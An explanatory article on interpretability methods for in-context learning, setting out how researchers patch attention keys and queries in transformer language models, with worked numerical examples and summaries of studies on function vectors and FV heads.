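# Patching attention keys and queries to find where a language model holds the task in in-context learning

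## In-context learning, attention heads and activation patching

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, so the examples act only through activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes the text. Something in those activations must differ between a prompt that demonstrates antonyms and one that demonstrates French translation, and researchers want to know where that difference is. Much of the search has focused on attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another using vectors called keys, queries and values. The task might be held in the keys at the examples, in the query at the end of the prompt, or in neither alone. To find out, researchers copy keys or queries from one run of the model into another and see how the answer changes.

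### The parts of a few-shot prompt

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". The two completed pairs are the *demonstrations*. A token is the unit of text the model processes, a word or a piece of one, and "Red" and "Green" are *label tokens* because they state a demonstration's output. "Corn" is the *test input*. The last arrow is the *final position*, where the model predicts the answer. Without the demonstrations, "Corn →" is a zero-shot prompt, and nothing in it favours a colour over a plural or a translation.

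The word "query" has two meanings in this literature. Hendel and colleagues, like many others, use it for the test input, "Corn", but it is also the name of one of the three attention vectors. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses, and writes "ICL query" for the test input and "Query" for the vector. From here on, "query" means only the vector.

### One attention head, step by step

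A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. It starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only the heads carry information between positions. Pythia 6.9B, an open model common in this research, has 32 layers of 32 heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own result to the residual stream, so it makes sense to study them one at a time.

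Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ when it reaches the head. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what position $i$ is looking for, the key $k_i$ what it offers for matching, and the value $v_i$ what the head copies from it when another position attends to it. To update position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $i$ up to and including $t$. The result is a *score*:

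$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key or query, often 64 or 128. (Many models also rotate keys and queries by an angle that depends on position before they take this product.) The softmax function then turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted sum of values, which a fourth matrix maps back into the residual stream:

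$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(s_{ti})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{tj})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i$$

Attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the middle score rises, to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first position loses almost a third of its weight although its key hasn't changed.

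Elhage and colleagues use these formulas to show that a head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its values and output matrix determine what it moves from there. One could record all of a model's attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, which would isolate what the heads move from where they attend.

Because the attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. Usually it goes to the first token of the prompt, which then acts as an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to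 the first token. It also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is the shortest in that head, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream while attending to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the key at the sink is short too, but points so nearly in the direction of the queries that its score is still high. Building a separate, learned sink into the model does not reliably prevent the first token from acting as one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when this was tried, the first token still received most of the idle attention in several heads.

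If a patch weakens the match between the query and the demonstrations' keys, a head may attend to the sink and contribute little to the output, rather than shifting attention from one demonstration to another.

### What a key can hold and what a query can hold

The sums above run only over positions up to $t$ because such models generate text from left to right. This restriction, called the *causal mask*, gives the final position access to more of the prompt than the demonstrations have. In the colour prompt, the key at "Red" can reflect "Apple", the arrow and "Red" itself. The key at "Green" can also reflect the whole first demonstration. Neither key can reflect "Corn", which comes later. The query at the final position can draw on both demonstrations, the test input and the format.

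A key does not always depend on all the tokens the mask allows. In the first layer, it depends only on its own token and position. In later layers, it can also contain context that earlier heads have copied to its position. The standard example of a head that uses such keys is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. A head in an earlier layer first copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so the key at B contains the information that B comes after A. The query at the second A matches that key because of this information, which the token B alone could not supply. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when an earlier head feeds a later head's keys, Q-composition when it feeds the queries,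 and V-composition when it feeds the values.

The architecture doesn't determine where a model holds the task. The model could work out the task at the label tokens and store it in their keys, where a generic query could match it. Or the keys could describe only words and labels, with the model assembling the task only at the final arrow.

### Activation patching

To decide between such possibilities, researchers intervene. *Activation patching* means overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, describe a procedure that comes down to this:

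1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. Run the model on one of them and save the activations. This is the *source run*.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, the *target run*, and at a chosen component and position replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the computation proceed and compare the output with what the target run gives unpatched.

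*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives a pair of prompts for an antonym task. The intact prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", and the right answer is "Dirty". The corrupted prompt, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", keeps the labels and the test input but changes the example inputs, so the inputs and labels are no longer antonyms.

An experimenter can copy an activation from the intact run into the corrupted run. If "Dirty" comes back, that activation was *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. The experimenter can also copy a corrupted activation into the intact run. If "Dirty" disappears, the original activation was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. If the answer needs both activations A and B, restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting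 either one breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one works and corrupting one changes nothing. Attention largely follows the first pattern, because a high score requires a query and a key that match. So failing to restore the task by patching keys alone is weak evidence that the keys do not matter.

Patching an activation can restore an answer that the model computed in earlier components, because an activation in layer 20 includes what layers 1 to 19 contributed to it. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English word pairs in the same format, so the components that handle English words or arrows will appear to have no effect.

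The source prompt can demonstrate a different valid task instead of being corrupted, and the experiment then tests whether the target run switches to that task. Some experimenters measure accuracy, and others measure the probability of one answer or the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. These measures can disagree. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) set the outputs of a group of heads in Pythia-410M to zero (an *ablation*, which is a blunter intervention than a patch). The average margin fell by 0.14 nats, while accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen because a small shift can correct the answer on one prompt while a much larger shift on another prompt changes no answer.

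### Function vectors and the heads that write them

In 2023, two groups used patching to show that one vector at the final position can carry a whole task. Most of the current work starts from this finding.

Hendel and colleagues gave a model a prompt with demonstrations and took the residual stream at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. They used a dummy test input, "Plum", so that the vector would not contain information about the real one. They then patched this vector into the arrow of a zero-shot prompt with the real test input. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for unpatched zero-shot runs. The vector could even override demonstrations of a different task. When the prompt showed examples of "next letter" and the vector patched in at the arrow came from "convert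 to upper case", LLaMA wrote the capital letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, went down to the level of heads. For each head they averaged its output at the final position over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the labels in fresh prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer showed any rule, and patched in the average output of one head at a time. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

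$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

with $\tilde p$ the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output there and $\bar a$ its average over intact prompts. Averaged over tasks, this number is near zero for most heads and large for a few, mainly in the early-middle layers. These are the *FV heads*, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's *function vector*, or FV. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used the top 10 heads. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream at the final position raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled labels, and from 5.5% to 57.5% with no demonstrations at all. For Llama 2 (70B) the zero-shot figure went from 8.2% to 83.8%. (They tested only on items that the model gets right with ten proper demonstrations, so the figures come close to the share of the model's ability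 that the vector recovers.) At the final position the FV heads attend mostly to the label tokens.

That attention pattern resembles an induction head's, and induction heads had until then been the leading explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by feeding the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measuring how much attention the head placed, during the repeat, on the token after the earlier copy. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score did not overlap; in the others, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated, which had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the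 strongest FV heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. Many FV heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw an FV head become an induction head.

Later work suggests that function vectors encode more than the task. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, so they mix the task with its format. Wang split heads that respond to the demonstrated labels into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which work against it. Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. I don't think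 either result refutes Todd and colleagues, whose vectors clearly do induce tasks.

### Why a patch of the whole output is too coarse

An FV head's output at the final position carries task information, but the output alone doesn't show how that information got there, because quite different changes inside a head can produce the same output. As an example, we use a toy head that sees two positions, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scalar values 1 and 0. We leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ and the output matrix.

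| Change | Query | Keys | Values | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73 |
| New query | (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Keys swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Values swapped | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27 |

Copying the output 0.27 into another run has the same effect whichever row it came from. The attention weights would identify the swapped values but would not distinguish the new query from the swapped keys.

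The same holds for real heads and real demonstrations. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) splits the change that demonstrations make to a head's weighted sum of values into three terms:

$$\lambda r \;-\; \lambda z \;+\; (1-\lambda)(z' - z)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations, $r$ is the average value retrieved from them, $z$ is the head's result without demonstrations, and $z'$ is its result over the remaining tokens when demonstrations are present. Adding demonstrations brings in new content, reduces the weight on the old content, and changes the old content itself. Keys and queries affect the output through $\lambda$ and the weighting within $r$, while values affect it through $r$ and $z'$. Patching the whole output replaces the combined result.

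Separating the contributions of queries, keys and values requires patching inside the attention head. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) reports that the first version of path patching, in 2022, already measured one head's influence on the key, query or value input of another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) copy only the query at the final position and leave every key in place. Wang and colleagues save queries, keys and values separately so that they can replace one kind and hold the others fixed.

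## How keys and queries are patched

Patching a key or a query means overwriting that vector inside an attention head just before the head computes its scores. Patching the query at the final position directly changes the head's output only at that position, whereas patching a key in a demonstration can change it at every later position. In many models several heads share each key, so the patch affects all of them. These wider effects cause most of the complications of key patching.

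### Building aligned prompts

Both procedures need two prompts that match position by position, so that a vector saved at position 40 of the source run can be inserted at position 40 of the target run. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models of 3 to 4 billion parameters classify short sentences under arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They build twin prompts, which are identical token for token except inside one span. The choice of span determines what a patch can reveal. If the twin replaces one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the key at that demonstration's label token may change. If the twin replaces only the test input, the causal mask keeps every key at the demonstrations identical in both runs, so patching those keys has no effect.

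Tokenizers split words into different numbers of tokens, so prompts must be aligned carefully. Wang and colleagues swap a demonstration only for another from the same task with the same number of tokens. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses three-word patterns such as A, B, A. She chooses only words that form a single token and do not merge with the separator beside them, and she checks each prompt's length before running it.

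It also helps if different effects of a patch lead to different answers. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed such pairs for a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their task is visual lookup, not in-context learning, but the design carries over. The model sees four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and has to answer a question like "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs differ in the shape they ask for and in the order of the shapes. The letters are such that five outcomes give five different answers:

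- The patch does nothing, and the target's own letter comes out.
- The patch copies the source's finished answer.
- The patch moves the source's choice of panel, and the model reads the target's letter in that panel.
- The patch moves only the request, so the model finds the source's shape in the target's image.
- The patch moves only the layout, so the model looks where the target's shape would be in the source's image.

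Replacing the queries of eight heads at the word that names the shape produced the "request" answer in 81.0% of cases. Patching the source's image keys into eight heads produced the "layout" answer in 83.1%. A score that recorded only whether the model kept its original answer would not have distinguished these two effects.

### Patching a query

Write $t$ for the final position.

1. Choose the heads to patch.
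2. Run the model on the source prompt and save each chosen head's query at $t$, written $q_t^{\text{src}}$.
3. Start a run on the target prompt. At each chosen head, replace the query at $t$ with the saved one, and leave the keys and values alone.
4. Recompute that head's scores at $t$ against the target's own keys, then apply the softmax and combine the target's own values as usual. Only the formula for the scores changes:

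$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t^{\text{src}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

5. Let the remaining layers run normally, and compare the output with that of the unpatched target run.

In practice, step 3 takes a few lines of code attached to the model (a "hook"), and the model's existing code does step 4.

Sen Sharma and colleagues use prompts in which the model must pick one kind of item from a list. The kind might be a fruit in the source prompt and a vehicle in the target prompt. The two lists share no items, but the target list also contains a fruit. If the patched model picks that fruit, the saved query cannot have carried it over as a finished answer, because that fruit never appeared in the source prompt.

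### Patching a key

Patching keys requires choosing a set $S$ of earlier positions, such as the label tokens or all the tokens of one demonstration, and keeping the query at the final position fixed.

1. Choose the heads and the positions in $S$.
2. Run the model on the target prompt without changes and save the query at $t$ in the heads under study.
3. Run the model on the source prompt and save the keys at the positions in $S$.
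4. Run the target prompt again. Replace the keys at $S$ with the source's keys, write the saved target query back in at $t$, and leave the values alone.
5. Recompute the scores at $t$. They change only at $S$:

$$s_{ti} = \begin{cases} q_t \cdot k_i^{\text{src}}/\sqrt{d} & \text{if } i \in S \\ q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

6. Apply the softmax over all positions, not just those in $S$. Then finish the run and measure the output.

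Step 2 matters when the patch covers more than one layer. Patching a key in layer 10 changes what that layer's heads add to the residual stream at the final position, and the queries in layers 11 and up depend on that stream. Without step 2, the experimenter would change both keys and queries while reporting a change only to the keys. Wang and colleagues therefore use two passes, the first to save the queries and the second to patch the keys.

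Wang and colleagues take source keys from other prompts for the same task. Some demonstrations are ambiguous: "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. They replace the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones, and then do the reverse. A key from another prompt could ordinarily also carry information about earlier demonstrations in that prompt, so they use an *uncontextualized run*. In this run, the demonstrations and the test input cannot attend to one another, so each key reflects only its own demonstration and its position. The final position can still attend to all the demonstrations and the test input.

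The source keys can also come from the target prompt itself. With a patched query already in place, Sen Sharma and colleagues swap the keys of two items in one list during a single pass. They use only single-token items. The swap changes only which item each key belongs to.

### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to two demonstrations with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its query, which already includes the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, is (2, 0). The scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$ and 0.119. Let the first demonstration's value be +1, which favours the correct label, and the second's be −1, which favours the other.

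| Run | Query | Keys | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | (2, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 | +0.76 |
| Query patched | (0, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.881 | −0.76 |
| First key patched | (2, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The query patch reverses the head's preference, but the key patch only removes it. A key's dot product with the query (2, 0) depends only on the key's first coordinate, which is 0 for both keys after the key patch. To reverse the preference by patching keys, the experimenter would also have to change the second key to (1, 0).

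Replacing one query changes the score of every position in the prompt, while replacing one key changes only one score, so the smaller effect of the key patch doesn't show that the keys matter less. The imbalance is even larger in a prompt with ten demonstrations. A comparison between key and query patches should state how many keys the experimenter replaced.

### Which tokens read the new key

Later demonstrations and the test input attend to a demonstration, as the final position does. If an experimenter overwrites one of the demonstration's keys in the ordinary way, all of these tokens use the new key, and their residual streams change. The patch then affects the final position both directly and through the other tokens.

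Gao and Gao patch in this way, and their work shows how it can produce an empty result. In one experiment they exchange the two labels throughout the prompt and copy the keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt into the intact one. Doing this at every layer lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B by 7.18 nats, exactly as much as exchanging the labels in the text did. But this has to happen in any transformer, even one with random weights:

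1. The two prompts have the same tokens everywhere except at the label positions, so the residual streams elsewhere start out equal.
2. Suppose they are still equal at the input to some layer. A token outside the label positions then has the same query in both runs. It reads the same keys and values from the other unchanged positions, and the patch supplies the source's keys and values at the labels.
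3. Its attention output is therefore the same as in the source run, and so is the output of the feed-forward network. The streams are still equal at the next layer.
4. The final position is one of these tokens, so its prediction is the source run's prediction.

This result confirms only that the code works. A patch becomes informative when it leaves out some of the keys or values. In SmolLM3, for example, copying only the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried 2.94 of the 5.55 nats. The argument also doesn't apply to patching keys without values, because step 2 requires both.

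Wang and colleagues restrict the patch instead to the attention update of the final position. All other tokens go on using the original keys. One way to code this relies on the key-value cache, the store of past keys and values that language models keep when they generate text:

1. Process every token of the target prompt except the last, and store the keys and values.
2. Overwrite the stored keys at $S$.
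3. Process the last token on top of the edited cache.

The model has finished processing the earlier tokens by the time the keys change, so only the final position can attend to the new keys. Gandikota and colleagues use a similar arrangement, caching everything up to the end of the image and recomputing the text after it. Without a patch, this reproduced the model's ordinary scores for the letters to within $7 \times 10^{-5}$. This check is worth running in any such experiment.

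Patching keys for the final position alone can give a different result from patching them for all later tokens. Suppose that in a prompt of fruit colours, the token "Corn" attends to the demonstrations and the final arrow then attends to "Corn" to get the result. Only the patch for all later tokens would affect this route. The restricted patch measures the final position's direct use of the keys, so a null result does not show that the demonstrations' keys are irrelevant to the answer.

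An experimenter can also use path patching to narrow the patch to one earlier head's effect on one later head's keys. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) set out the procedure for GPT-2 small. In one pass, the experimenter patches the earlier head's output, freezes the outputs of all other heads at their original values, and records the later head's resulting key. In a final pass on the original prompt, the experimenter replaces only that key with the recorded value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing two arrangements that ordinary patching can't tell apart. Component A may affect C only through B, or it may affect C directly while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

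### How many heads to change

A patch on one head may do little even if the head matters. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that replacing a single head's query was often too weak to change the model's answer, because other heads worked against the change. They therefore search for a set of heads, learning a number $m$ for each head that is 1 if the head gets the source's query and 0 if it doesn't:

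$$q_t \leftarrow m\, q_t^{\text{src}} + (1-m)\, q_t^{\text{target}}$$

During this search, the heads outside the set receive the query saved from the unpatched target run, so their queries cannot change in response to the patch. When Sen Sharma and colleagues score the finished set, they overwrite only the selected heads, so the others can respond to the patch. This second method is closer to how the model normally runs, and it is the right one for claims about the model's answer.

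Wang and colleagues instead patch all heads. This avoids having to choose which heads to patch, but the result alone does not show which ones were responsible.

Patching the keys of "one head" can affect several heads, because many current models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. The language part of Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads per layer and 8 key-value groups, so four heads share each set of keys. *MetaSteer* (2026), which adapts models by training small changes to their attention matrices, describes how one change on the key side alters the attention of every head in the group, each through its own query. Overwriting the keys of eight groups in such a model therefore alters the attention of 32 heads, so comparing it with a patch to the queries of eight heads would favour the keys.

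To patch a key for just one head, the experimenter has to work on the scores. Gandikota and colleagues do it this way:

1. From the source run, take the keys of the group that the head reads.
2. Compute the scores between the target's query in that one head and these keys.
3. Put the new scores in place of the old ones at the chosen positions, in that head only. Its scores elsewhere stay as they were.
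4. Apply the softmax and combine the target's own values.

The new keys don't affect the other three heads. Limiting the patch to one head in this way requires access to the scores before the softmax, which the fast attention code in common use doesn't expose. Gandikota and colleagues load the model with a slower implementation that does. Wessel describes another way, using TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research. It makes a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head, so that each head has its own key to patch. Alternatively, one can treat the group as the unit and report results by group, as Gao and Gao do when they locate where the model reads the label's identity.

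### Before or after rotation and normalization

A key or query passes through several steps on its way to the score, and one can save it after any of them. Gao and Gao write the full sequence for a query as

$$q_t = \text{RoPE}_t\big(\gamma_q \odot \text{norm}(W_Q x_t)\big)$$

and the sequence for a key has the same form. The learned matrix comes first. Some models, including Qwen3, then normalize the vector to a standard size and multiply each dimension by a learned gain $\gamma$. The Llama and SmolLM3 models that Gao and Gao study omit this step. Last comes *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which turns the vector through angles proportional to its position. If $R$ is the rotation for one position, the score between a query at $t$ and a key at $i$ is

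$$(R^t q)\cdot(R^i k) = q \cdot R^{\,i-t}k$$

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the prompt.

If the source and target vectors come from the same position, it makes no difference whether the experimenter saves them before or after the rotation. Gandikota and colleagues save queries after it, and their prompts line up exactly. If the positions differ, a vector saved after the rotation brings its old position with it. *KVBoost* (2026), which reuses stored keys to speed up text generation, gives the example of a key stored at position 50. It cannot serve at position 1050 without an extra rotation by 1,000 positions. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026), also about making generation cheaper, writes the correction for moving a key from position $p$ to $p'$ as

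$$k' = R^{p'} (R^{p})^{-1} k$$

It leaves the value unchanged, because values carry no rotation.

Even a small shift in position can distort a patch. In the standard encoding, the fastest-turning pair of dimensions rotates by one radian per token. Moving a key by three tokens without correcting it leaves that pair pointing almost the opposite way, while the slowest pairs hardly move. Such a patch could lower a score without changing anything about the task. Sen Sharma and colleagues avoid this by saving queries before the rotation, so the target run applies the rotation for its own position.

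The normalization causes no problem when a patch replaces one whole vector with another from the same head, since the head would normalize both in the same way. It matters when the patch uses an average. The average of the queries (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which has length 1.41 where the originals had length 2. Normalizing after averaging restores the full length, but if the queries are normalized only before averaging, the average stays short, so all its scores shrink and the attention spreads out more evenly. Sen Sharma and colleagues average queries over several versions of a source prompt with the matching item in different places, but they work mainly with Llama, which doesn't have this normalization.

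### Holding a component at its intact value

When a patch changes the answer, one can test whether the effect passes through a particular later component by *holding* that component, which means applying the patch while forcing the component to keep its value from the unpatched run. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls this freezing. If the effect disappears, it was passing through the held component, and if it survives, it reaches the answer by another route.

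Gao and Gao use this to find what reads the class of the test input. They take a twin prompt whose test sentence belongs to the other class, which moves the margin in Qwen3-4B by −1.33 nats. Copying in the outputs of just two heads at the final position, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, produces −0.53 nats, or 40% of that. They then repeat this patch while holding various later components:

| Held at intact values | Effect of the patch (nats) |
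|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.53 |
| Attention queries, layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
| Attention queries, layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| Feed-forward networks, layers 30–35 | −0.66 |

About three quarters of the effect disappears when the queries of layers 24–29 cannot change, and almost all of it disappears when the queries up to layer 35 cannot change. So the output of the two heads acts almost entirely by changing what later heads attend to. The effect grows in the last row because the late feed-forward networks normally counteract the change, and holding them fixed prevents this. The shares that pass through different components therefore need not add up to 100%.

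Gandikota and colleagues got an even clearer result with queries. When they copied in the source's outputs for 16 heads at the word naming the shape, their model answered with the letter from the source's chosen panel in 85.9% of cases. When they kept this patch but held the final-position queries of 32 later heads at their unpatched values, the original answer returned in 98.4% of cases.

Holding a query blocks everything that would have reached the head through that query, whether directly or through a third head. Path patching can tell these two routes apart. The key-patching procedure above already holds the query by writing its saved value back in. Comparing results with and without this step shows how much of the effect depends on later queries changing in response.

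### What to measure

Attention weights are the most direct measure. Wang and colleagues average the weight that the FV heads give to each demonstration, over 100 prompts per setting. They also record the total weight on all demonstrations together, because a head can shift its attention from one demonstration to another, or withdraw it from all of them. To measure how concentrated the attention is, they use a normalized entropy,

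$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th demonstration's share of the attention that goes to the $n$ demonstrations. It is 1 when they all get the same share and 0 when one gets everything. None of these figures establishes that the answer changed. A head can turn to a token whose value adds little, or later heads can cancel what it adds.

The margin measures the effect on the answer. For labels of one token, it equals the difference between the two labels' *logits*, the raw scores the model assigns to next tokens before converting them to probabilities, because the normalizing term is the same for both labels and cancels. In the worked example, suppose the rest of the model contributes 0.5 nats in favour of the correct label and the head's output adds directly to the margin in nats. The margin is 1.26 without a patch, −0.26 with the query patched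 and 0.50 with the key patched. The key patch lowers the margin by 0.76 nats, but the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy would not change.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for measures based on the logit difference for this reason. In its task, the model chooses between two names whose logits differ by about 3.5 on average. The paper reports the fraction of this difference that a patch removes. A patch that lowered the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 would score 86%, although the model would still prefer the same name.

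Using the logit of a single answer is riskier because a patch can also raise the logits of competing answers. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the queries of 79 heads of a known type that copies concepts from earlier text. The target item's logit rose by 5.23 on average, but the model ranked that item first among the listed items in only 8% of cases.

Probabilities distort effects in a different way. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 against one alternative, lowering its logit by 1 takes it to 0.27. If it starts at 0.01, the same change takes it only to 0.004. A component that works against the answer can therefore be missed in a run where the answer is already unlikely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes this problem and reports that the choice of measure can also change which positions appear important. In its experiments patching feed-forward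 outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject stood out much more by probability than by logit difference.

Wang and colleagues need a measure of how good a function vector is, and for this they look outside the patched prompt. They do the following:

1. Run the few-shot prompt with the patch in place and add up the outputs of the FV heads at the final position. This gives a function vector $v$ for that one prompt, where earlier work averaged over many.
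2. Take a set of zero-shot prompts for the same task and add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at the final position, at layer $\ell$.
3. Record how often the model gives the right answer.
4. Repeat over a range of layers and scales, and keep the best result:

$$\text{Acc}_{\max}(v) = \max_{\ell,\,\alpha}\ \text{Acc}^{(\ell,\alpha)}(v)$$

For Gemma 2 2B, they use 20 FV heads, layers 0 to 9 and scales from 1 to 25.

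The search over scales is necessary. Wessel added a function vector for her A, B, A rule to the same model at layer 12, on prompts with no demonstrations, where the model's accuracy is 1% by itself:

| Scale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 2 | 22 | 55 | 86 | 84.5 | 21.5 |

At a fixed scale of 1, the vector would have looked useless. But searching over scales can also hide the effect of a patch. Suppose a key patch sends half of the FV heads' attention to an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero. The function vector keeps its direction but becomes about half as long. Doubling $\alpha$ makes up for that, so the best injection accuracy stays about the same as long as the required scale is within the search range. Nothing doubles the vector in the patched prompt, so the margin could fall sharply there. Injection accuracy also measures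 only the effect of what the FV heads write. If the patch changes the answer through other heads, such as heads that copy a label directly from a demonstration, only the margin will change.

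## The view that the demonstrations' keys carry the task

On this view, a model does most of the computation for in-context learning before it reaches the test input. As it processes each demonstration, it encodes what the demonstration shows in the keys at those positions. The query at the final position can then stay much the same from task to task, because it matches any key that marks a demonstrated rule, and the keys determine where the attention goes.

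The causal mask makes this view somewhat plausible at first, because whatever the model stores in a demonstration's keys has to work for any test input that might follow. A generic query would also be easy to learn, because the arrow before the answer is the same in every prompt of a given format.

The view makes a prediction that a patch can test. Dividing one attention weight by another cancels the denominator of the softmax:

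$$\frac{\alpha_{ti}}{\alpha_{tj}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

With the query fixed, how much more a head attends to position $i$ than to position $j$ depends only on the difference between their keys. If the keys carry the mark, replacing them should shift the head's attention to match the new keys.

### Demonstrations that differ in how much they reveal

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the demonstrations are all about equally informative, and a head has little reason to prefer one over another. Wang and colleagues found that the attention of the FV heads then mostly follows position, with later demonstrations getting more. To bring out the effect of content, they mixed ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in the same prompt, for five tasks:

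| Task | Ambiguous | Unambiguous | Rival reading of the ambiguous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | let → let | make → made | Copy the word |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂 → 堂 | 卫 → 衛 | Copy the character |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 | onion → 玉ねぎ | Translate into Chinese |
| English to French | menu → menu | soldier → soldat | Copy the word |
| Capitalize | Jupiter → Jupiter | indigo → Indigo | Copy the word |

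On these prompts, the FV heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations. They did so even in the uncontextualized run, where Wang and colleagues zeroed every attention weight between different demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the test input.

The preference therefore can't come from a comparison the model made while reading the demonstrations. But the final position still attends to the demonstrations in every layer, so its query in the upper layers can contain information from all of them.

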